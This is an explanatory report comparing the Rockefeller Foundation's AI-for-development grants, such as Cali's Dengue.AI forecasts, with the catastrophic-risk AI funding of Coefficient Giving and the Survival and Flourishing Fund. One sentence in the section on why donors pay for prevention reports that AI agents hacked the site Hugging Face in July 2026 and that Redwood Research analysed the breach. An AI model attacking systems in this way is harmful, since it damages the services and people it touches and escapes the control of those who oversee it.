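# The Rockefeller Foundation's AI priorities compared with those of AI safety funders

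## Who are the funders, and what do "AI ethics" and "AI safety" mean?

The Rockefeller Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are philanthropic funders that support work on artificial intelligence for different purposes. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American foundation established in 1913, pays mainly for the use of AI in public services, development and work. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and SFF spend their AI money mainly on preventing catastrophes from advanced systems. SFF organises grant rounds funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are two communities that have argued for years over which dangers deserve attention. Whether the difference between the funders matches the difference between these communities depends on what the terms mean and on how each funder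 organises its budget.

### The terms

AI ethics is work on harms that AI does to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, and on who holds power over the technology. A typical project is an audit of whether a face-recognition system misidentifies dark-skinned women more often than light-skinned men. Much of this research is also called "responsible AI". The Survival and Flourishing Fund is better known for worrying about extinction, but its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes a small grant of $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University.

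AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with the research centre Stanford PACS, Coefficient Giving chair Cari Tuna gave the example of testing whether the newest models have dangerous abilities in hacking or biological research. AI safety overlaps with AI ethics. A government that uses AI to watch dissidents is already abusing its power, and the same conduct on a larger scale is one of the misuses that safety researchers fear.

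Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

AI for development is the use of AI to improve health, income, public services and climate resilience, chiefly for poorer people. For example, FarmerChat, an app from the organisation Digital Green, gives farmers advice in several languages, based on their location and weather. Reporting on its 2025 results, the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) said the app had handled more than 10 million queries across six countries. AI for development differs from AI ethics, though the two are easily confused because both concern people alive today, often people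 with little power. A farming app can reach millions without anyone having studied discrimination or surveillance, and some people working in AI ethics argue that a system should not be used at all.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on global health and wellbeing in such an era includes ideas for projects that take this prospect seriously, such as helping emerging economies withstand AI's disruption of their labour markets.

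A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a funder expects a grant to produce a result. For example, Coefficient Giving supports MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety. The money pays for training, and graduates are expected to take jobs at AI companies, research groups and government bodies, where their work makes dangerous failures less likely. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) provides evidence for the middle of this chain. The first cohort had five fellows, cohorts now have around 100, and MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The letter gives no comparable figure for how much their work reduces failures.

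### Where the money comes from and who decides

John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, set up the Rockefeller Foundation, which still spends from the endowment his fortune created. A board of trustees governs the foundation, and no living donor directs it. Its president, Rajiv Shah, previously ran the US government's aid agency. By its own count, the foundation has invested $30 billion over 113 years.

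Two other organizations carry the Rockefeller name, but their grants are not Rockefeller Foundation grants. Five grandsons of John D. Rockefeller started the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in 1940. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which grew out of the office that handled the family's giving, is a non-profit that advises other donors and hosts charitable projects on their behalf. Each has its own board and budget. A search for "Rockefeller" in a grants database can return grants from all three.

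Coefficient Giving is funded by living donors, and for most of its history these were essentially one couple, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It began as a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, which researches the most cost-effective charities in global health. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organisation in June 2017. Good Ventures has no staff, so Coefficient's staff choose causes, investigate applicants and recommend grants. They look for important problems that other donors neglect and that money can help solve.

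Coefficient Giving makes day-to-day decisions at a low level of the organisation. It says that under its current procedure, a typical grant in AI safety or biosecurity needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The donors still have a say over larger questions, such as how fast to spend. Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient deferred to that wish more in 2026 than before, according to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

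Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly because its sources of money had changed. Outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, which was becoming less accurate. Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 by November, according to the announcement of the new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). People also confused the organisation with better-known ones, and "open" had referred partly to a habit of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the staff had given up as they grew. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) also describes how the old programmes became funds that any large donor can join, each featuring its own grants in place of one central database. Documents from before the change use the old name.

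SFF is far smaller than Coefficient, and its budget has varied more. It distributed $2.01 million in its late 2019 round. The totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $42 million for 2023, including $9.62 million that a separate programme organised, and about $24 million for 2024. For 2026, SFF expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. In 2025, twelve evaluators assessed applications on behalf of a single funder, Tallinn, who could adjust the amounts at the end.

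### What the totals count

For 2025, the Rockefeller Foundation reports awarding more than $350 million across 235 grants and investments. Coefficient Giving reports directing over $1 billion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million. These figures measure different things, but they give a fair idea of relative size.

Rockefeller's total includes both grants and programme-related investments, which are loans made or stakes bought for charitable purposes, whose money the foundation may get back. The $32 billion in the same release is capital that Rockefeller says it helped bring to charitable projects, $29 billion of it indirectly, rather than the foundation's own spending. Coefficient's billion covers all the causes it supports, including malaria, housing policy and farm animal welfare, and includes over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Nearly $10 million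 of SFF's $34.33 million is in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipients raise money elsewhere.

The share that goes to AI is even harder to compare. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. Coefficient has also published a wider count for 2025, which adds security and field-building and comes to $351 million. By that measure, it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. SFF mostly recommends organisations that work on AI, with a few in biosecurity and other fields.

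The Rockefeller Foundation's release gives no total for AI. It breaks down the year's spending by region, with the largest amount, more than $133 million, going to Africa, and the AI work is part of projects with other purposes. Any total would therefore depend on how grants are counted. If a health ministry uses a statistical model to predict dengue, one analyst might count the whole grant as AI, another only the cost of the software, and a third might count all of it as health. Rockefeller spends less on AI than Coefficient under any method, since its 2025 awards for all purposes were about as large as Coefficient's commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Coefficient committed roughly the same amount again in August 2026 alone.

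### AI as a tool and AI as a cause

The missing total reflects the Rockefeller Foundation's use of AI as a tool within its other programs. The foundation describes itself as using AI and other new technologies to make large bets in energy, food, health and finance. It also uses AI in its work on jobs, and it judges AI grants by their effects on harvests, infections or incomes. The headings of the 2025 release are frontier technology, community-driven models and data, and none of them covers the dangers of AI itself.

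Coefficient treats those dangers as a separate cause, with its own staff and money. The organisation's president, Emily Oehlsen, oversees work on global catastrophic risks, including AI and biosecurity. Otis Reid leads a separate portfolio for global health and wellbeing. Coefficient therefore works to help the poor as well as to prevent hypothetical disasters, though someone who looked only at its AI grants could miss this.

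Coefficient had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July it raised the sum to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. The money funds work such as vaccination in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and adding iron to wheat flour in India. GiveWell's grants from all donors totaled $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The largest grant in Coefficient's history is also for health. Coefficient and GiveWell are together paying $276 million for bed nets against malaria in the Congo. Coefficient's share is $212 million, more than the $160 million for Resolution.

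The 2026 figures are a poor basis for projecting later years, because Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge and ties it to expected donations that depend on the price of very volatile assets. Beliefs about AI played a secondary part in the decision. Coefficient and Good Ventures think that transformative AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that less aid is needed later, which is a reason to spend a fixed sum for health sooner. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and Reid disagree on how soon such AI might arrive.

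Causes can still compete for money when a funder keeps separate portfolios. Berger concedes in his letter that Coefficient still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions", so funding alignment research may sometimes leave less money for malaria. The GiveWell commitment does show that a funder of AI safety need not neglect poverty. But it doesn't answer the same criticism of SFF, which has no comparable budget for global health. For 2026, SFF added climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement as themes, at an estimated $2–4 million each.

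Coefficient also doesn't strictly separate AI as a tool from AI as a cause. In the Stanford PACS interview, Tuna lists among its successes early support for David Baker, a Nobel laureate who uses AI to design proteins for new vaccines. In its 2025 essay on the new name, Coefficient describes the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in farm research before the Green Revolution as one of philanthropy's greatest wins.

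Coefficient Giving combines the two halves of its work in a call for proposals on global health in an era of transformative AI. In the call, it acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and growth does not focus on the possibility of transformative AI. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice for researchers, the call is worth $10–30 million and excludes the development of new AI tools, models or applications for specific health outcomes. A new system for predicting dengue outbreaks, like the one the Rockefeller Foundation supports in Cali, Colombia, would probably not qualify.

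## What does the Rockefeller Foundation fund in AI, and how is it meant to help?

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2025). In November 2020, it granted $495,000 to support COVID-19 testing in Bogotá, according to a Rockefeller Foundation grant record. A laboratory there mixed samples from several people to use fewer tests, and used AI to help decide how to group them.

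In 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation and OpenAI brought together more than 40 civic leaders from six continents. According to the foundation, participants said that cities needed talent, tools and resources to apply AI responsibly. The foundation later supported projects in Cali, Cape Town and Rio de Janeiro. By November 2025 it said it had invested more than $18 million in AI, including in BlueConduit, which helps American cities find lead water pipes, and the farming organisation Digital Green. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave almost nine times that amount in 2025 alone.

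The Rockefeller Foundation says it puts "inclusivity and equity at the center" of its AI work. Its overview of the programme, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Development*, describes the foundation's job as linking philanthropies and technology companies with local organisations. On this view, the main problem with AI is that poorer people may not benefit from it. For example, a grant can pay for a flood warning system in a neighbourhood that can't afford one, where companies have little reason to build it and the city may lack the staff to do so.

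### The current programmes

The foundation's recent announcements combine its own money, partners' money and money it hopes others will add. Of the amounts below, only the $100 million for jobs is clearly Rockefeller's own.

| Programme | Announced | Money | Whose money | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Readiness Project | November 2025 | Not stated | Rockefeller supports the Center for Civic Futures | All 50 US states, plus territories and tribal nations |
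| Big Bet on Good Jobs for America | April 2026 | $100 million over three years | Rockefeller | 1.6 million more good jobs |
| Emergent Grid Project | September 2026 | Unclear | Run by Rockefeller's charitable affiliate | Electricity for about 85,000 people |
| Cities Deliver | October 2026 | $50 million | Rockefeller and the OpenAI Foundation jointly | Up to 100 million city residents |
| All In for Jobs | October 2026 | Over $800 million committed, $1 billion sought | More than 20 foundations together | 500,000 people in good jobs |

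The two jobs programmes respond to AI more than they use it. The $100 million will fund tests of ways to get people into work, such as job training, easier access to childcare and looser credential requirements, according to Axios' *Rockefeller Foundation's $100M jobs bet targets AI disruption*. One early idea is to pay the upfront cost of training for health care jobs. The foundation plans to start in 20 or 30 communities and eventually reach 250. All In for Jobs also aims to reach up to 250 communities, over five years, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026). Rockefeller's $100 million may be part of the $800 million the partners have committed, so adding the two figures could double-count the money.

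Two other programmes help governments use AI. The Center for Civic Futures, a non-profit, runs a network of state officials responsible for AI. The AI Readiness Project extends that network from about 30 states to the whole country, and planned at least ten state pilots in 2026 on tasks such as updating old computer code. Cities Deliver will pay non-profits and other civil society institutions that work with city governments on health, jobs, environmental shocks or contact with residents. Grants run from $500,000 to $2 million, so $50 million would cover 25 to 100 of them. Applications closed on 29 November 2026.

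The Emergent Grid Project uses AI computing as a source of demand for electricity. Companies often build mini-grids, which are small local power networks, with room for future demand, so much of the power goes unsold in the early years and grants have to cover the shortfall. The project will place a small amount of computing equipment beside mini-grids in countries including Sierra Leone, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and sell the computing to customers. If that brings in enough money, villages will need less subsidy. One risk is that the computers will compete with households for power. The Rockefeller Foundation promises an independent evaluation of whether the arrangement makes electricity less affordable or reliable for the community.

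In one of its smaller commitments, the Rockefeller Foundation joined Google's philanthropic arm in giving a combined $4 million for a tool that answers questions about aid and debt. The foundation's *ONE Data Launches AI Platform That Transforms International Development Sector* describes the tool. The foundation also backs the Institute for Human Flourishing, a new research and policy lab introduced in its *As World Leaders Gather at the UN*.

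### Forecasting dengue in Cali

Dengue.AI is a good example of these grants because the university that built it has published details of its design and testing. Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. In 2024, Cali, Colombia, recorded 1,520 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 937 nationally. With Rockefeller's money, Universidad Icesi, a private university in the city, began work on Dengue.AI in December 2024 to forecast where cases would rise.

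The system combines data on weather, past cases, mosquitoes, population and geography, according to Universidad Icesi's *Dengue gives no warning. Cali does* (2026). It covers 174 areas of one square kilometre each. Cali's own climate records were too poor for forecasts at that scale, so the team used satellite data. The key predictor is the number of cases four weeks earlier, according to Universidad Icesi's *The dual architecture of Dengue.IA Cali* (2026). The model estimates cases up to three weeks ahead. The city's health department has been testing it since 1 August 2025.

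A second model turns the forecasts into advice. Nobody had data on how well past measures had worked in Cali, so the team could not train a model on results. Instead, it consulted 14 experts using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The resulting model uses 54 indicators of local conditions and 19 strategies. Typical recommendations are fumigation, home visits and cleaning storm drains. Because the advice rests on expert judgement, it could be mediocre even if the forecasts were excellent.

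For each neighbourhood at risk, the system proposes three strategies and city officials choose among them, project leader Robin Castro explains in *Icesi ayuda a rastrear el dengue en Cali* (2026), a report in the Cali newspaper El País. Castro sees time as the main benefit, because public health measures need administrative approval and three weeks' warning lets officials start the paperwork before an outbreak.

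The foundation and the university report different results for the forecasts. The Rockefeller Foundation's *DengueAI* (2026), a press release dated 4 May, says the model predicted outbreaks with "93% effectiveness". It adds that experts checked 91 priority zones over three months and found the system right more than 90 per cent of the time about when risk was rising. Universidad Icesi's *DengueIA* (2026), which has the same date and covers the same zones, says the system was right in about 76 per cent of cases and explains that the 93 per cent is a Spearman coefficient. A translation error can't explain the difference, because the foundation's Spanish version, also titled *DengueIA* (2026), has the same figure as the English.

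A Spearman coefficient measures how closely two lists agree in their order. Suppose three neighbourhoods have 40, 20 and 10 cases, and a model forecast 20, 10 and 5. Every forecast is half the true number, yet the coefficient is a perfect 1 because the order is right. A score of 0.93 is high, but it does not mean that the model predicts 93 per cent of outbreaks. A good ranking helps a city decide where to send its crews first.

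The score also needs a baseline. If dengue tends to stay in the same neighbourhoods, a map of last month's cases might rank them nearly as well without AI. Neither announcement includes that comparison. The 76 per cent figure is closer to what a health official needs to know, but the university does not say how many of the errors were missed rises and how many were false alarms.

The real test of the system would be whether fewer people catch dengue. Universidad Icesi's *Términos de referencia para contratación de agente* (2025), the brief for an outside evaluator, lists three measures: how efficiently the city uses its resources, how fast it responds to alerts, and how far deaths fall in the areas where it acts. The brief does not include a comparison with similar neighbourhoods that go without the system. The final evaluation was due on 30 April 2026, but neither the university nor the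 foundation appears to have published it.

Without a comparison group, a fall in dengue would be hard to interpret. The Rockefeller Foundation acknowledges in *Using Artificial Intelligence, Cali Takes Action Against Dengue* (2025) that cases in Cali were already declining before the health department began testing the forecasts. The city was also releasing mosquitoes that carry Wolbachia, a bacterium that makes them less able to pass on the virus. The releases were due to protect more than 75 per cent of the city, and official data from earlier phases showed cases down by 41 to 54 per cent in treated areas, according to Jackson's *Cali Combats Dengue Fever with Wolbachia*. Dengue.AI might also have helped, but a before-and-after count could not separate its effect from that of the mosquitoes. The foundation's impact report, *Dengue.AI*, is nevertheless headlined "AI is Preventing the Next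 Outbreak".

### From pilot to public service

Cali fits a four-step theory of change. A grant pays for a pilot, the pilot produces evidence, a public body learns to run the tool, and other places adopt it. The foundation's call for proposals, *Cities Deliver*, follows much the same order. "Seed" grants of under $1 million pay for a pilot, which should show that the tool works, that people use it, and what it would take to keep it going. "Scale" grants of $1–2 million go to tools with early results. These succeed if they reach more people and have a credible route to long-term funding, such as a government budget. All grants last 24 months, and the foundation holds back half the money until the grantee documents a milestone midway.

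Cali has reached the third step, because the health department takes charge of running the models under an agreement signed in May 2026. The foundation also plans to support an expansion to Cartagena, which would be the fourth step. The second step is the weakest, because the evidence so far is about forecasts. The theory also requires that officials act earlier than they otherwise would and that acting earlier prevents infections.

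There is a reasonable case for expanding without waiting for proof. A forecast probably costs little to run once built, and an 18-month project in one city is unlikely to detect a change in deaths. Waiting could leave other cities without a useful warning. But Cartagena could also use the expansion to learn, at little cost, whether the forecasts help, by giving them to a random half of its districts first and comparing the two halves.

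The Rockefeller Foundation gave $200,000 for a pilot in Rio de Janeiro, according to its *Columbia University* grant record. Columbia's centre in Rio used the grant to build a WhatsApp chatbot that warns residents of two poor areas about floods and passes their reports to the city's operations centre. The city already had much of the public capacity for this project. Its technology agency had spent 2020 to 2025 joining up data from separate departments, according to Abbud's *How AI Is Helping Rio de Janeiro Respond to Climate Disasters*. A city that has not done this work may find the chatbot much harder to copy than the size of the grant suggests.

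### Is "people reached" a good measure?

Many of the foundation's targets count people reached, which is a weak measure of benefit. Dengue.AI's target of 2.2 million people, for example, is the total population of the areas it covers. Cities Deliver is intended to reach up to 100 million residents with $50 million, or 50 cents each. Some of them may get a service that changes their lives, but others may just live in a city whose staff have a new tool.

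Rio's figures are more specific but have a similar weakness. In a test during a February storm, the project sent messages to 2,000 residents, and Abbud reports read rates of up to 65 per cent. Residents have to read a warning to benefit from it, but they also have to act on it, for example by moving furniture or leaving the house in time. Abbud describes one case in which a report through the chatbot brought city officials to help a 65-year-old woman as floodwater entered her yard, but he gives no comparison with residents who had no chatbot.

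In the foundation's defence, reach can be measured long before health or income. For some services, it is also right to count the whole population. Clearing mosquitoes from a street protects everyone who lives there, whether or not they know about Dengue.AI. The foundation also sometimes asks for more than reach, as with the evidence it wants from seed grants and the independent evaluation of the African mini-grids.

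Projects can also measure something better at low cost. Rio's technology agency found that many people were losing a government cash benefit because they had not renewed their registration. It reports that a single WhatsApp reminder cut missed renewals by 7 per cent. Keeping a benefit matters directly to a poor household, and a city could test the effect properly by sending the reminder to some people a month before others. The objection is therefore strong against the headline targets but weaker against the projects, some of which could produce good evidence if the foundation insisted on it.

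### Dependence on AI companies

Cities Deliver raises a different worry, because one of its two funders, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, controls the company OpenAI. If OpenAI supplied the model for a pilot, it could profit from a project its own parent helped pay for. The foundation has pledged $1 billion in grants over a year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, and its *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* presents a programme for applying advanced AI to problems that communities face now. A city might use grant money to build its benefits office around a frontier company's model, then have to pay whatever the company charges once the grant ends. The company could also withdraw the model or change its terms.

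The earlier projects offer a partial answer. Icesi developed Dengue.AI's models itself, and Cali's health department now runs them. Rio's chatbot runs within the city's own systems, and the city owns and maintains the platform. Residents still reach it through WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, so the city doesn't control the channel. That may be a sensible tradeoff, since nearly every smartphone in Brazil has WhatsApp and warnings only help if people open the app that carries them.

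Cities Deliver wants its larger grants to have a route to government funding. This protects a service when philanthropic funding ends, but a city that pays an AI company every year still depends on that company. It would be more useful for the city to keep its own data and be able to switch to another company's model without rebuilding the service. Whether Cities Deliver leaves cities heavily reliant on AI companies will depend on details like these in the projects it chooses.

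Refusing company money also has a downside, because many cities cannot build advanced AI themselves and might then buy the same products with less help and on weaker terms. The partnership could still make Rockefeller slower to fund critics of OpenAI or campaigns for stricter regulation. Safety funders face a similar question over their ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

### Catastrophic risk and rules for developers

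None of the Rockefeller programmes described here pays for work on catastrophic risk or on rules for the companies that develop AI. The foundation promises "safe, inclusive AI innovations" in its overview of AI for development, but it mentions neither subject there or in its announcement of the AI Readiness Project. Some of its 235 awards in 2025 may be exceptions. The foundation addresses job loss more directly than any other danger from AI. It helps workers adapt to the technology but does not try to change how companies build it.

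The foundation's work with US states, through the AI Readiness Project, comes closest to AI safety. One of the project's working groups is drafting guardrails for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Another is developing ways to check AI systems for poor performance and bias. Both efforts are meant for governments that use AI, but they could influence developers indirectly. The project also produces templates for government purchasing, and a state could refuse to buy a system if its developer won't let outsiders test it. The state would still have no say over a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use or sold only to private customers.

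## What do Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pay for, and how is it meant to help?

Coefficient Giving spends most of its AI money on catastrophic risk, which Rockefeller's AI programmes leave out. In October 2025 it renamed its AI programme from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI, partly because some people thought it opposed technology in general. The programme's priorities stayed the same. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), most of the best opportunities for donors lie in preventing the worst outcomes, because markets neglect prevention, competition discourages caution and governments respond slowly.

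### Why donors might need to pay for prevention

Prevention is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. A method that stops AI systems from helping to make biological weapons would protect everyone, including people who never buy an AI product. A company that developed it would pay the whole cost but could charge for only a small part of the benefit, so companies will tend to invest too little.

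Competition makes this worse. Suppose two companies could each spend an extra three months testing a new model. Each might be glad to wait if the other did, but a company that waits alone may lose customers, so both have a reason to release early. A government could require both to test. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He thinks donors can help people build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire those people.

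Berger's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient helped to start and gave $36 million in November 2025. When AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main groups to analyse the breach. He says Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. This suggests that donors had paid for expertise that OpenAI lacked, or at least wanted from outside. It is weaker evidence that such funding helps prevent attacks, since Redwood came in after this one.

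Companies pay for some safety work themselves, because customers dislike products that misbehave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares his company to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses 90, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Coefficient's argument still holds, because it requires only that companies do less safety work than would be best for everyone. But since companies already do some, a donor should look for work that they would not have done anyway.

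### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient compares causes by how much harm a problem does (importance), how little money already goes to it (neglectedness), and how much progress more money would bring (tractability). The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which credits Coefficient with creating the test, developed a quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* explains that multiplying the three factors gives the rough value of working on a problem.

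One way to calculate the good done per extra dollar is to multiply the good that a full solution would do by the share of the problem that doubling current spending would solve, then divide by current spending. The table shows this calculation for two problems, preventing an AI catastrophe and preventing flood deaths in one city. All the numbers are invented.

| | AI catastrophe | Floods in one city |
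|---|---|---|
| Deaths a full solution would prevent | 10 million (a 1% chance of 1 billion deaths) | 500 |
| Money already spent | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Share solved by doubling the money | 1% | 20% |
| Cost of preventing one death | $10,000 | $200,000 |

At these rates, Redwood's $36 million would prevent 3,600 deaths on average, while the $200,000 that Rockefeller gave for Rio's flood chatbot would prevent one. The AI grant would therefore prevent 20 times as many deaths per dollar. Floods are more neglected and easier to reduce under the table's assumptions, but AI puts far more lives at stake. Berger similarly described the original case for AI safety to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome."

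This conclusion depends on guesses. If doubling the money solved 0.05 per cent of the AI problem instead of 1 per cent, the two grants would come out equal, and nobody has data that could distinguish between those figures, whereas a city can count its floods. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, made a related complaint in a debate with Berger in July 2026, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* He said that much of the reasoning about events centuries away is guesswork. The example above avoids that problem, since the billion people in it could all be alive today, but the chance of catastrophe and the effect of a grant are still guesses.

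The test is also limited because it compares causes, whereas donors usually choose between particular projects, as the essay *Evaluation frameworks* points out. An excellent flood project could do more good than a poor AI project. AI safety is also becoming less neglected. By outside estimates, its main funders will give roughly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. If the rest of the example stayed the same, that would cut the value of an extra dollar to a third of what it was.

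Coefficient uses the test to decide whether a cause has enough good opportunities to justify a fund. If the cause does, Coefficient hires someone to run the fund and commits money for several years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. It will stay out of some areas if it can't find the right person.

### Coefficient's AI grants

Coefficient Giving's AI fund has made more than 570 grants, according to *Navigating Transformative AI*. It supports technical research, governance, training, and new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrived soon. Berger says Coefficient has no single theory of change for AI and spreads its funding across different approaches. He compares much of its giving to venture capital, where perhaps 1 per cent of investments produce nearly all the value.

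Technical safety giving more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million. Coefficient Giving explains that more capable models had made useful experiments easier to run, so the field was short of money and people more than ideas. Its staff published a detailed list of research they wanted, simplified approvals and made more than 200 technical grants that year.

Governance grants pay for people to work out rules for safe AI development and to advise those who could adopt them. Such rules could affect every company at once, which a research result can't do unless companies choose to use it. But a governance grant can fail completely if legislators ignore the advice, and its effect is hard to separate from that of other efforts to influence the same law.

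The training programme MATS is Coefficient's favourite example of an early grant that succeeded. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The programme is now much larger and admits only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so many of its participants might have found jobs in AI safety anyway. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much the training adds. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

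Coefficient Giving is betting that good founders are scarcer than money. Its call for founders of new organisations, *Project Tailwind*, seeks people willing to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient's grantmakers have published a list of projects they want, but they expect the best founders to have strong ideas of their own.

Coefficient Giving's first grant to Resolution, an organisation that started in June 2026, was $160 million, announced the following month, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of this, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The money pays for researchers and computing, including AI systems that do part of the research. Resolution hopes to find alignment methods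 that deserve more confidence than today's, or else evidence of why alignment is hard. It will also give a small part of the grant to others.

Coefficient, Resolution's only funder for now, confirmed the grant just six weeks after the first conversation, which is very fast for such a large bet on a new organisation. Making part of the grant conditional limits the loss if hiring goes badly, but not if well-staffed research leads nowhere. Coefficient's reason for hurrying is that AI is moving quickly, and research may be useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

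In March 2026, before this grant, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because grantmakers' time was scarce and helping to create new organisations takes far more of it per dollar than renewing old grants. He hoped for an increase but gave priority to longer-term growth. Outsiders estimated that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, somewhat more than its own count, and forecast $1 billion for 2026. By August, their forecast looked much more accurate than Berger's warning. Large grants are probably part of the reason, since Resolution's alone is larger than all the technical grants of 2025 combined.

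### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

In SFF's S-process, short for "simulation process", several recommenders judge applications separately and an algorithm combines their judgements. Each recommender states how much good the next dollar to each applicant would do, given what the applicant already has. This value usually falls as the grant grows, since an organisation pays for its most useful work first. In the algorithm, the recommenders then take turns giving out money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

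Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000. Each applicant wants up to $200,000. The scores are invented and show how much each recommender values an applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana: first, second | Ben: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8 | 6, 5 |
| Training course | 6, 5 | 7, 4 |
| Law clinic | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the lab, which she scores at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the law clinic, which he scores at 8. Ana then gives the lab a second $100,000, because she scores that at 8 and a first $100,000 for the course at 6. Ben gives the last $100,000 to the course, which he scores at 7. The lab ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each. If they had averaged their scores instead, the lab and the course would have received $200,000 each and the clinic nothing.

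SFF intends this result because it would rather fund a project that excites one recommender than one that everyone mildly likes. This helps unusual projects that a committee might reject, but it also allows one person's mistake to get funded. In the real process, recommenders discuss their scores and revise them before the final calculation, so the others can try to talk Ben out of the law clinic.

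Jaan Tallinn has a great deal of power under the algorithm, because he decides how far to defer to each recommender and adjusts the final grants. In 2025 the six recommenders in the Main group allocated $14.97 million. The three in the Freedom group allocated $13.99 million, far above the $2–4 million that SFF had expected, and the three in the Fairness group allocated $1.8 million. A simulated recommender that averaged everyone's scores allocated the remaining $3.58 million. The group names are a poor guide to what the money funded, because recommenders often funded applications from outside their own group.

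About $29 million of the $34.33 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity, according to outside estimates. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, received the largest recommendation, at just over $2 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, received $1.6 million. MIRI's two leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were both Main recommenders, but nearly all of its money came from the Freedom group. Tallinn's own priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, so his approach relies on restraining companies as well as on research.

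SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows how the fund would have spent more money. The biosecurity group SecureBio would get $780,000 of an extra $5 million, but only $950,000 of an extra $15 million. Between the same two scenarios, the grant to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would rise from $220,000 to $1.21 million. Other donors can use these figures to see where SFF's recommenders think a further gift would do the most good.

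SFF funding makes some organisations less reliant on Coefficient, though often only slightly. Both funders supported the research group FAR.AI, which secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). SFF recommended $919,000, most of it as a matching pledge.

### Can money from AI companies pay for AI safety?

Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, so their wealth has grown with the value of a company whose work they consider dangerous. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth $1.75 trillion. A safety funder whose budget depends on an AI company's share price may be reluctant to support people who want to slow that company down.

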